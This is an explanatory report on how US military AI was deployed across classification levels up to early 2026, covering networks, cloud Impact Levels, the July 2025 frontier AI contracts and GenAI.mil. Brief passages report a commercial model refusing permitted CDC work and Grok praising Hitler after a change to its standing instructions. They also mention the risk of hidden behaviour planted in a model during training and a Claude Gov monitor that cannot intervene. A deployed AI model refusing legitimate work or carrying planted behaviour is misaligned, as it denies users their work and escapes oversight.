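# Military AI deployment across classification levels as of February 2026

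## Classification levels, military networks and what it takes to run an AI model on them

On 11 February 2026, Jeans and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that the Pentagon was pressing the leading AI companies to put their models on its classified networks without many of the usual restrictions. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. The frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time, were Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

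Military staff could already use some of these models, but what they could use them for depended on how secret the information was, whose software and cloud the model ran on, and what the contract allowed.

### Levels of secrecy and the networks that carry them

President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three classification levels for US government information, based on the damage to national security that an official can reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure. Information is Top Secret if the expected damage is "exceptionally grave", Secret if it is "serious", and Confidential if it is less than serious. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, weapons systems, foreign relations, and intelligence sources and methods. If there is significant doubt about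 the level, the lower one applies.

People who summarise classified material must carry its markings over to the summary, so a language model's summary of ten Secret reports is normally Secret too. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something damaging that no single item does. Military officials want language models largely because they can combine information from scattered documents. A model that has seen only unclassified files could therefore, in principle, produce an answer that belongs on a classified network.

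Controlled unclassified information is a large body of material below the Confidential level that is not classified but that the government may not freely release. Salesforce's compliance page *DoD IL4* lists export-controlled data, personal details and health records as examples.

The Pentagon keeps these kinds of information on separate networks. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) provides the military's shared networks. Its *DISN Connection Process Guide* pairs NIPRNet with sensitive unclassified information, SIPRNet with Secret information, and JWICS with Top Secret and "sensitive compartmented" information. Compartmented information is intelligence that only people approved for a particular source or programme may read. Compartments restrict access further but are not a fourth level of classification.

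NIPRNet, the office network, carries e-mail, web pages and file transfers, and DISA's *SBU IP* describes a protected route from it to the public internet. A sergeant files a travel claim on NIPRNet. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, provides much the same services for Secret material, and DoD's *Secret IP* calls it the department's largest command and control network of its kind. An officer would use it to circulate a draft plan for next week's air operations.

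JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, began as the core network of military intelligence. An analyst might use it to send colleagues a report based on an intercepted call. A network's classification level is the highest level of material it may carry, and JWICS also carries a good deal of less secret work. In DoD's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*, Suzanne White, then deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that users had come to treat JWICS as "the daily system" and might stay on it instead of switching to SIPRNet and back.

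Because the networks are separate, an AI model on NIPRNet cannot read a file on SIPRNet, and users may not paste the file across. The Pentagon must therefore install the model separately on each network, and each installation needs its own approval.

### Impact Levels and where they stop

Frontier models run on large banks of specialised chips, usually in a cloud company's data centre, so the Pentagon's rules for cloud services determine where most of them can run. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sets out four Impact Levels (IL2, IL4, IL5 and IL6), based on the type of information and the harm that would follow if someone stole it, corrupted it or made it unavailable.

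| Impact Level | What it admits | How users connect |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information that is not controlled | The cloud provider's ordinary internet connection |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | A Pentagon gateway that monitors the traffic |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | A Pentagon gateway that monitors the traffic |
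| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet |

National security systems, listed in the IL5 row, are used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces or operating weapons. Some hold no classified information, so they can appear at an unclassified level.

A company cannot move from IL5 to IL6 by tightening its settings, because IL6 requires a separate cloud. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* lists the main conditions. The provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to government work and house it in facilities approved for classified information. The environment must be closed, self-contained and connected only to SIPRNet. Federal customers may share hardware if software keeps their data apart, but the provider must physically separate them from everyone else, including state and local governments. Extra citizenship rules apply to staff with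 access to the data; cleared US citizens operate Microsoft's own IL6 cloud.

IL6 is the highest level on the scale and covers classified work only up to Secret, though journalists and vendors often use it as shorthand for "cleared for classified work". DISA excludes missions above Secret from its guide and refers them to other Pentagon policies. An earlier DoD cloud guide also pointed to the rules of the intelligence community, the group of US agencies that includes the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and noted that this community offers its own approved clouds above Secret.

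The central rule for intelligence community systems is Intelligence Community Directive 503. Its current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and replaced the 2015 version. Under the directive, an agency assesses the risk of each system and decides whether to authorise it. Microsoft holds such authorisations for its Top Secret cloud and a separate approval for the buildings under Directive 705. Agencies may accept one another's security assessments if the standards are compatible, which avoids some duplication.

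The boundary between the two regimes was not entirely settled. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a contract that lets it buy cloud services at every classification level. ExecutiveGov quoted Ryan McArthur, who manages that contract at DISA, as saying his office was still working out who should be responsible for authorisation when the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies share Secret clouds. An IL6 approval therefore does not show that a model may run on JWICS.

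### From the lab's servers to a Secret network

When a member of the public asks ChatGPT a question, the question travels over the internet to servers that the lab (the company that develops the model) owns or rents. That route does not exist on SIPRNet, where getting an answer takes a series of steps that several organisations can delay.

Running an AI model on a classified network first requires a company that is allowed to do classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, vets companies and grants them facility clearances. Anthropic obtained one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026 in the lawsuit Anthropic brought after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.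 A lab can shorten the process by working through a partner that already has accredited systems. Anthropic did this in November 2024 with AWS and the data-analysis contractor Palantir, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024).

The partner, or the lab, then needs an accredited cloud. DISA assesses the provider against FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the US government's common programme for cloud security, and adds military requirements, with a further set for classified data. If the service passes, DISA issues a provisional authorisation at a stated Impact Level. The authorisation covers particular services, not the whole company. For example, Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* describes an IL5 authorisation that covers specific products and requires customers to use a prescribed security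 package. Military buyers value an authorisation mainly because they can reuse it. AWS says a programme office that builds on an authorised cloud spends less time assessing its own system.

Next, engineers copy in the trained model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn a question into an answer. An IL6 cloud connects only to SIPRNet, so the weights must be stored on machines inside the cloud. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the model before anyone relies on it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, testers give Claude prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with baselines from other runs and with human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not perform or supervise these evaluations.

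Even after a cloud has been accredited and the model inside it tested, nobody may use the system until it has an authority to operate. The mission owner, the Pentagon's term for the person responsible for a particular system, is usually a programme manager. They must make a business case, arrange for a cyber-defence team to watch the system, register its network connections and work through the department's risk management process. An authorising official then grants the authority to operate if the remaining risk is acceptable. People often confuse this authority, which lets a particular system run in the cloud for a particular purpose, with DISA's provisional authorisation, which means that the cloud is fit to host Secret systems in general.

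DISA requires users to log in with government-issued digital credentials, normally held on a smart card. The mission owner decides who gets an account, so nearly everyone on a classified network may lack access to a model that runs on it. Those with access rarely see the lab's own chat page and instead work in a host platform, the software and cloud service through which they reach the model. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software and appearing only in certain places within it.

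Each update repeats part of the process. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model that replaces the old one entirely, and the testing starts over. A source close to Palantir, speaking of the technical exchange, told *Scientific American* that it was "simple to swap out the models". The reviews and approvals around it are slower. Kahn was talking about these when he called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Classified users have to wait for the approvals, so they may well be working with an older version than the public has.

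### What the lab can no longer see or change

The best evidence of how much control a lab keeps once its weights are inside a closed network comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over that question. On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable its model or alter its behaviour during military operations. In an April filing, which Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summarised, the company replied that after deployment it had no visibility into its models, no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch".

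In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's account that a deployed Claude model is static and does not learn from use, drift or degrade. The court also accepted that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down the model, or read the prompts that military users type. Most of the technical detail comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector business, who is not a neutral witness, but the government offered nothing to rebut it and relied on parts of it in its own argument. By 24 March Michael had also stopped claiming that the company could interfere during an operation, and wrote only of the risk from model updates. The finding therefore looks solid for Anthropic's models, but it does not automatically apply to other labs, whose contracts could in principle give them more access.

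Updates are the remaining way for a lab to affect the model. A lab could in theory build something unwanted into the next version, and the judge accepted that many software suppliers could attempt this without detection. Testing before each installation is the defence against this. A lab that objects to how the military uses its model could also refuse to supply a new version, but the copy already installed would keep running.

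### Safeguards, usage policies and the law

In reports about military AI, "restrictions" can mean technical safeguards, the lab's usage policy, or the law. These work in different ways, and removing one leaves the others in place.

The lab trains some safeguards into the model's weights, so the model tends to decline certain requests wherever it is deployed. Other safeguards are separate programs that scan prompts and answers and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, has only a weak safeguard of this second kind. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

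Safeguards can block work that no contract forbids. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts even though nobody had broken any terms. The safeguards were designed for the general public, so Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for specialists.

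A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a lab's model, and the customer, or the host platform on the customer's behalf, agrees to it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's policy for military work "a purely contractual limit", one that the company has no technical means of enforcing and no direct way of checking. Because the lab cannot see prompts on a closed network, it will learn of a breach only if someone tells it. The policy still has force because government lawyers and contractors generally take contract terms seriously, but it depends more on the customer's good faith than a trained refusal does.

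The Pentagon must obey the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the laws of war regardless of its contract with an AI lab. The lab has no special role in applying those laws. Jeans and Seetharaman reported that Pentagon officials argued they should be free to deploy commercial AI tools as long as they complied with American law. The "any lawful use" clause, also worded "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes", writes this view into the contract. It lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, so the lab's own prohibitions no longer apply.

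Much of the disagreement is about whether the law already prohibits the uses that worry the labs. If it does, a usage policy adds little except a private company's say over matters that Congress and the courts should settle. On surveillance, Anthropic answered that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. On that view, some lawful surveillance is still unacceptable, and a contract is one of the few places to prohibit it.

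An "any lawful use" clause does not change a model's weights, so the model may still refuse requests from a military user with the broadest contract if the lab has not trained a more permissive version. It is equally possible for a model to answer nearly everything while the usage policy prohibits some of those requests.

### Contracted, authorised, available, in use

Announcements about military AI tend not to distinguish between four stages. A model is contracted when the lab or a host platform has agreed to supply it. It is authorised when security officials have approved the system that contains it; a provisional authorisation for the underlying cloud is not enough. It is available when users can log in. It is in use when there is evidence that people have done real work with it. Each term applies to a specific network, since a model can be at different stages on NIPRNet and SIPRNet.

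Suppose a fictional lab, Larkspur, signs an agreement with the Pentagon in January that covers classified work with its model, Wren, and a newspaper prints the headline "Military gets Wren for secret missions". The headline is true only in the sense that a contract exists. In June an authorising official approves one planning application that runs Wren in an IL6 cloud. Wren is now authorised for that application, but a captain at a SIPRNet terminal still cannot log in to it. In September the application opens to 300 planners at a single headquarters, and no one else on the network can use it. If by December the planners have tried it only in practice exercises, Wren has still not been used on a real mission.

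Suppose also that Wren has been open to hundreds of thousands of people on NIPRNet since March. A second newspaper can then print "Troops already use Wren every day", which is true of travel claims and memos. A reader who combines the two headlines will conclude that troops use Wren every day on secret missions, which is false and nobody has reported.

Models can take months to reach users after officials announce them. In December 2025 Pentagon officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join GenAI.mil, the department's web portal for commercial AI models on unclassified work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that users could log in to both models there on 31 August 2026, at least eight months after the announcement.

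Public evidence gets thinner at each stage, from contract to authorisation, availability and use. Companies announce contracts, and cloud providers advertise their authorisations. Availability usually becomes public through a press release or a report from someone with access. Use on classified networks is mostly classified, and the public learns of it mainly from anonymous officials and court records.

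## The July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

On 14 July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for AI, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million, in *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). OpenAI had already announced its contract on 16 June, and the other three were new.

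### Paying for prototypes

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists each new award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". The Decoder explained that such agreements fall outside the standard federal procurement rules, which leaves the Pentagon and the company freer to negotiate terms. Under a prototype agreement, the Pentagon pays for something to try out without promising to buy the finished product. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* instead described the awards as indefinite-delivery contracts, under which an agency places orders as needs arise, but the official notice is the better authority.

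xAI's name does not appear in that notice. The third recipient, after Anthropic and Google, is a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. Since the CDAO announced only three new awards that day, AIQ Phase is almost certainly the company through which xAI holds its agreement.

The term was two years, although the notice gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, after only one. Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and federal spending records list July 2027 as the end date for all three July awards. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end in June 2026, but the Pentagon later extended it by a year.

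The CDAO said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An AI agent is a model that can take actions as well as produce text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) gave the example of planning a holiday, where an ordinary chatbot can suggest an itinerary, while an agent can book the hotels and restaurants with the user's credit card. A workflow is a sequence of such steps. In a supply office, an agent might check stock records, fill in an order for spare parts and send it to an officer for approval. The military had already tried agents for staff work. It severely restricted but did not ban projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorisation.

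The public learned little more about the work until September 2026, when a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The contracts name intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as areas in which the companies and the Pentagon would refine the models.

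Much of the work was advisory. All four companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a simulated crisis. In return, they could receive test datasets for military tasks, the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military operations and threats. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified settings. A company could therefore handle classified information under its agreement without having a model on a classified network.

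The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work. The Pentagon said it asked the companies because they know more than anyone else about what they will release next. This is true, and it is a good reason to consider their forecasts, but not to rely on them alone.

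### Two million dollars, not two hundred

News reports mostly gave the contracts' ceilings, which total $800 million. A ceiling is the most an agency may spend under an agreement. When it awarded the contracts, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company, about 1 percent of the ceiling, for a total of about $8 million. Obligated money is legally committed but not necessarily paid.

The gap between the two figures remained after February 2026, at least for OpenAI. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page on a commercial site that republishes federal spending records, shows total obligations of $1,999,999 to OpenAI as of 31 March 2026, one dollar more than nine months earlier. HigherGov's pages for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase show the original $1,999,998, but the Pentagon last updated those entries in August 2025, so they are weaker evidence about the following winter. All four pages list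 obligations but no separate figure for payments.

U.S. Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, made a larger commitment to OpenAI in October 2025, obligating $3.5 million for a year of "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That agreement got far less attention than OpenAI's contract with the $200 million ceiling.

The companies knew from the ceiling how far the work could grow without a new agreement. Reaching it depended on the CDAO exercising its options to buy more, which Breaking Defense noted in July 2025 was not guaranteed. Even $200 million would have been modest for OpenAI, which had reported annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025.

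### Four companies, four descriptions

The official notices describe all four awards in nearly the same words, as prototypes for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's office work. The companies' own announcements differ much more from one another.

In *Introducing OpenAI for Government*, OpenAI (2025) emphasised administrative work. It said it would help the Pentagon improve health care for service members and their families, examine data on programmes and purchases, and defend against cyberattacks, but it did not mention warfighting. It added that every use had to comply with its usage policies. Neither the official notice of the award nor the contract documents released in 2026 limit the work to administration, so the announcement alone gave too narrow an idea of it.

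Anthropic said it would work with the Pentagon to find the most useful applications and then build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning engineers would train the model further on military material. It would also help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and exchange performance data and feedback with the department. Anthropic cited its "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude suited sensitive work.

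Google's announcement was largely about its cloud. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025), a vice president at the company, wrote that the Pentagon "may deploy" Google's specialised AI chips, its data centres across the continental United States and Agentspace, its product for building and running AI agents. Kelly added that Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that customers can run cut off from the internet, had recently gained an IL6 authorisation and already held one for Top Secret. Google had obtained both authorisations separately from the contract, and they covered the cloud, not Gemini.

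xAI said the least about the contract itself. xAI (2025), in *Announcing xAI for Government*, presented a catalogue: Grok 4, search tools, custom models for national security and engineers with security clearances. It promised models "soon available in classified and other restricted environments". In the same announcement xAI said that federal agencies could now buy its products through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. That was a separate arrangement.

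### Contracted, and no further

The July 2025 awards put the four companies at the first of the four stages, contracted. They did not authorise any system or give anyone access to one. Staff could use language models in other ways, several of which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office listed in the same announcement. Military headquarters could use the Army's Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace, which ran on software from Ask Sage. Other users had AI models within data platforms such as the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for intelligence and command work. GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work, opened five months after the awards with only Gemini.

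The original agreements did not put the models on classified networks either; the Pentagon negotiated that later through amendments and follow-up deals. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI signed an expanded version of its contract on 6 February 2026 and a further version covering classified networks on 27 February. xAI also needed a new agreement, which a defence official confirmed to Axios on 23 February. When the Reuters report came out on 11 February, both companies had held Pentagon contracts for more than six months, but neither had a deal under those contracts to deploy its models on classified networks.

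The content of OpenAI's 6 February version is disputed. The Pentagon released a document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a military request. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that this was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. Both parties now give the same account, but neither has published the signed text, so the document is good evidence only of what the Pentagon wanted, not of what OpenAI accepted.

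The July award did not make Anthropic the only AI provider on classified networks, although the press commonly states that it did. Claude had been moving onto those networks through Palantir and Amazon since November 2024, and Anthropic wrote in its July announcement that Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks". Three competitors also received awards with the same ceiling and nearly the same description, so the award could hardly have given Anthropic an exclusive position. The press statement probably merges reports of the award with separate reports about Claude's availability. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) described Claude as the only model available until then in the military's most sensitive systems, but this availability did not depend on the July contract.

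The New York Times explainer *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (March 2026) reported that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology under the $200 million programme to analyse imagery and other intelligence data, separately from the Palantir partnership. Intelligence data are often classified, so this is hard to reconcile with The Intercept's account that Anthropic never signed the follow-up deal for classified networks. Anthropic may have had some classified access under the pilot that the released documents do not show, but it would have come after Claude's arrival through Palantir.

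Anthropic refused that deal because the Pentagon would not accept contractual prohibitions on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the "apparent cancellation" of the company's Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal judge overturned the designation in August.

### Objections to the awards

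Critics in 2025 asked what testing the Pentagon had done before it signed the contracts. When DefenseScoop asked, a defence official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" of the models during the prototype work and was applying "risk management practices" throughout, but the official would not elaborate.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called this a missed opportunity. He had been the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the organisations that became the CDAO. He thought the office should have said that it would work with the companies on testing. Shanahan was happy for staff to experiment, but he wanted the government to see the companies' test results and be able to run its own tests before anyone used a model for an intelligence assessment or an operational plan. He also asked whether the companies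 had given the government their model weights, which would allow a much closer examination. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them. It pointed to its "rigorous safety testing" and to an international certificate for managing AI responsibly.

The Pentagon's answer is reasonable for a prototype, since one purpose of building it is to find out what a model can and cannot do. Khlaaf, who had earlier worked on safety engineering at OpenAI, objected that experiments carry their own risks. If engineers fine-tune a model on military data, an outsider may be able to recover some of that data by studying the model's answers. This concern applied to Anthropic, which planned such fine-tuning, although a closed network makes it difficult for an outsider to get access to the answers. Khlaaf also raised the risk that someone may have planted hidden behaviour in a commercial model during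 training. A closed network helps less against this risk, because the behaviour would arrive with the model's weights. She also noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing.

The award to xAI drew the sharpest criticism. Days before the announcement, Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on Musk's social network X. CBS News reported that xAI said it had "quickly" patched the problem and released an upgraded Grok a day later. Khlaaf attributed the episode to a change xAI staff had made to the model's standing instructions. She thought it showed that a company, or an adversary, could push a military model towards a particular view.

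Glenn Parham, a former CDAO official who worked on the early stages of the contracts, told NBC News that nobody had discussed the project with xAI before he left in March 2025, although planning had begun under the Biden administration. "It kind of came out of nowhere," he said of xAI's inclusion. The Pentagon told NBC News that the risks did not warrant excluding the company.

In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk during his recent time as a special government employee with access to sensitive contracting data. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) also lists questions about what xAI would do under the contract, how the Pentagon would use Grok, and who would answer for any failures. Warren's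 suspicion of favouritism relied partly on Parham's account, which supports the claim that xAI was added late. But Parham had left almost four months before the Pentagon announced the award and could not say who added xAI or why.

It has since become harder to find out who is responsible for such decisions. In 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO under its research and engineering arm. In autumn 2026 it renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Donald Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now names only its head and principal deputy, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven.

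## GenAI.mil and Gemini: unclassified use by more than a million people

By February 2026, more people in the US military could use Google's Gemini than any other frontier model. They reached it through the GenAI.mil portal, which the Pentagon had opened on NIPRNet on 9 December 2025. Gemini had passed through all four stages on that network, from contracted to in use. The portal did not run on SIPRNet or JWICS, so nobody could use it on classified files.

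### An order to log in

The launch surprised much of the workforce. On 9 December, a pop-up appeared on office computers with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link. A senior Army official recalled in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* that people in the office wondered whether an adversary had hacked their machines. Lopez (2025) reported in the official Pentagon news story *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* that others suspected a cybersecurity test.

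Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all military personnel, civilians and contractors in an e-mail to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". His memo of the same day gave writing documents and doing research as typical uses and promised that Gemini would be the first of several applications, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). A panel on GenAI.mil listed Grok, ChatGPT and Claude as coming soon. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that Claude was still missing when Grok and ChatGPT arrived at the end of August 2026.

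Users logged in with their military smart cards from NIPRNet computers. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the official announcement, describes every tool on the portal as IL5. Staff could therefore enter controlled unclassified information into Gemini for Government, the portal's version, which they could not lawfully do with the public version.

Users still could not enter some kinds of unclassified information. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message to the whole force signed on 21 January, prohibits entering classified information, protected health information and personally identifiable information. The Navy set the same limits on health and personal data a week later, according to Edwards's *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (2026).

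The ban on personal data was awkward for office work, much of which concerns named people. Officials had relaxed it by 29 November 2026. The Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines, lists 36 categories of personal data that users may now enter, including Social Security numbers, names and ranks. If names and ranks needed specific permission, a Marine who pasted a draft award citation into Gemini in January was probably breaking the rule unless they first removed the name.

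In early 2026, GenAI.mil had the features of a good commercial chatbot. Users could chat, upload files, run longer research tasks and return to old chats. Retrieval-augmented generation and web grounding were meant to keep the answers accurate. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a set of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A supply sergeant could upload a long regulation, ask which form to file for a lost radio, and get an answer drawn from the right paragraph. Web grounding does something similar with pages from Google Search.

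The Marine Corps listed several other planned features without giving dates. These included tools for building AI agents, connections to the service's own data, an API that lets other software call the model, and a version of the portal on networks at higher classification levels.

### Five branches and the Coast Guard

On 2 February 2026, a Pentagon official said that GenAI.mil had reached 1.1 million "unique users" and that five of the six military branches had adopted it across the force, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Adoption did not mean the same thing in all five branches.

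The Navy went furthest, making GenAI.mil its mandatory platform. It gave all its commands until 30 April to move over and told them to report within 15 days every generative AI tool they had or planned, on both classified and unclassified systems. The Marine Corps made the portal its standard and required any unit that wanted a separate tool to get approval first, but still let Marines use other authorised systems, such as the Army's CamoGPT. Capt. Christopher Clark, the Marines' AI lead, described the change as a gain as well as a consolidation, saying in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform* that Marines had previously had no service-wide tool.

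The Air Force and Space Force adopted GenAI.mil together. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wrote on X that they were "phasing out legacy AI systems", ExecutiveGov reported. The Army opened the portal to all its staff but kept its existing AI tools. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) reported that CamoGPT would continue as a research platform and that the Army's Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace offered more than 23 commercial models. GenAI.mil was not the only approved platform for the Army or the Marine Corps, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* called it "the only approved AI platform" in February 2026.

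The Coast Guard was the exception because it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so Hegseth could offer it the portal but could not make the portal its standard. Its members had access almost from the start. On 17 December, the U.S. Coast Guard told all personnel in *ALCOAST 498/25* (2025) they could use GenAI.mil alongside several other tools, including Homeland Security's DHSChat.

The Coast Guard was also building its own assistant, Ask Hamilton. Cmdr. Jonathan White, who ran the service's cloud, data and AI branch, said in DefenseScoop's *Coast Guard hustling to refine and scale genAI 'Ask Hamilton' prototype* (2026) that he wanted it to answer from Coast Guard records rather than be "a generic chatbot". A marine inspector checking a ship, for example, would then not have to carry the relevant law around. White expected the prototype to go into full production in 2026, but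 in July MyCG's *AI tools update* (2026) still listed it as coming soon.

A week after the Pentagon official counted five branches, the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed adoption "spanning every Military Service". That is correct if it means people in all six services used the portal, but only five had formally chosen it.

### The end of NIPRGPT

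Before GenAI.mil, the military already had a chatbot for unclassified work called NIPRGPT. The Air Force Research Laboratory released it in June 2024 because leaders feared that troops would otherwise put sensitive data into public chatbots. It ran on customised commercial models, which the Air Force never named. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, they reportedly included Gemini and Claude. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried NIPRGPT within three months, and about 700,000 people across the Pentagon used it before it shut down.

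The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, citing cybersecurity and data governance concerns, and some AI companies argued that the Air Force was wasting money building what it could buy.

The Air Force had planned to retire NIPRGPT during 2026. After GenAI.mil opened, the Air Force changed the date to 31 December 2025, which gave users three weeks. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, based partly on an internal memo, reported that uploaded files would not move to the new portal automatically and that chat histories would become unavailable. The Air Force offered no export tool and told users to copy out or recreate any important material they had only in NIPRGPT. Finished memos and slides should already have been in official archives, so users were more likely to lose working files and the workflows they had built around the tool.

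The memo acknowledged that GenAI.mil might not meet every need. A defence official told DefenseScoop in December that people were "furious" that the new portal could do less than NIPRGPT, the system it replaced. The official also complained of "stovepiped commercial products", meaning separate tools that do not work together and would be hard for the department to stop using. However, NIPRGPT was an experiment that one service ran for everybody and another had blocked. A single portal that every branch accepted solved a real problem, even if some users lost features.

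### What the user counts measure

The Pentagon usually puts its workforce at about 3 million, including contractors, so the 1.1 million unique users in early February made up roughly 37 percent of it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later used a total of 3.5 million, which would make the share 31 percent. Many people in the workforce have little reason to use a chatbot at work. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Michael's directorate, pointed out in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that it includes "a lot of mechanics". The share among people with desk jobs was probably higher than 37 percent.

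A count of unique users includes each person once, so someone who opened the site in December after seeing the pop-up, typed one question and never came back counts as much as someone who used it every day. The total also does not fall when people stop using the site. The February figure is therefore good evidence that a very large number of people had access to the portal and had tried it, but it gives only an upper limit on how many used it regularly.

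Officials and reporters later blurred this distinction. In June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported 1.5 million daily users.

The figure of 1.5 million daily users is almost certainly wrong. CDO Magazine (2026) reported figures from Michael's own office in late May showing 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since the launch. That is about 44 prompts per user in over five months, or around two a week. It is also about half a million prompts per working day, so the average number of daily users could not have been much above half a million, even if each sent only one prompt. Conversations usually take several prompts, so the true average was probably far lower. Daily use would have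 had to multiply within weeks to reach 1.5 million.

The simpler explanation is that Michael was quoting the running total. Glassman had given 1.2 million in April, and the CDAO wrote on 23 June that over 1.6 million people "have used" the portal. Michael's 1.5 million fits between those figures.

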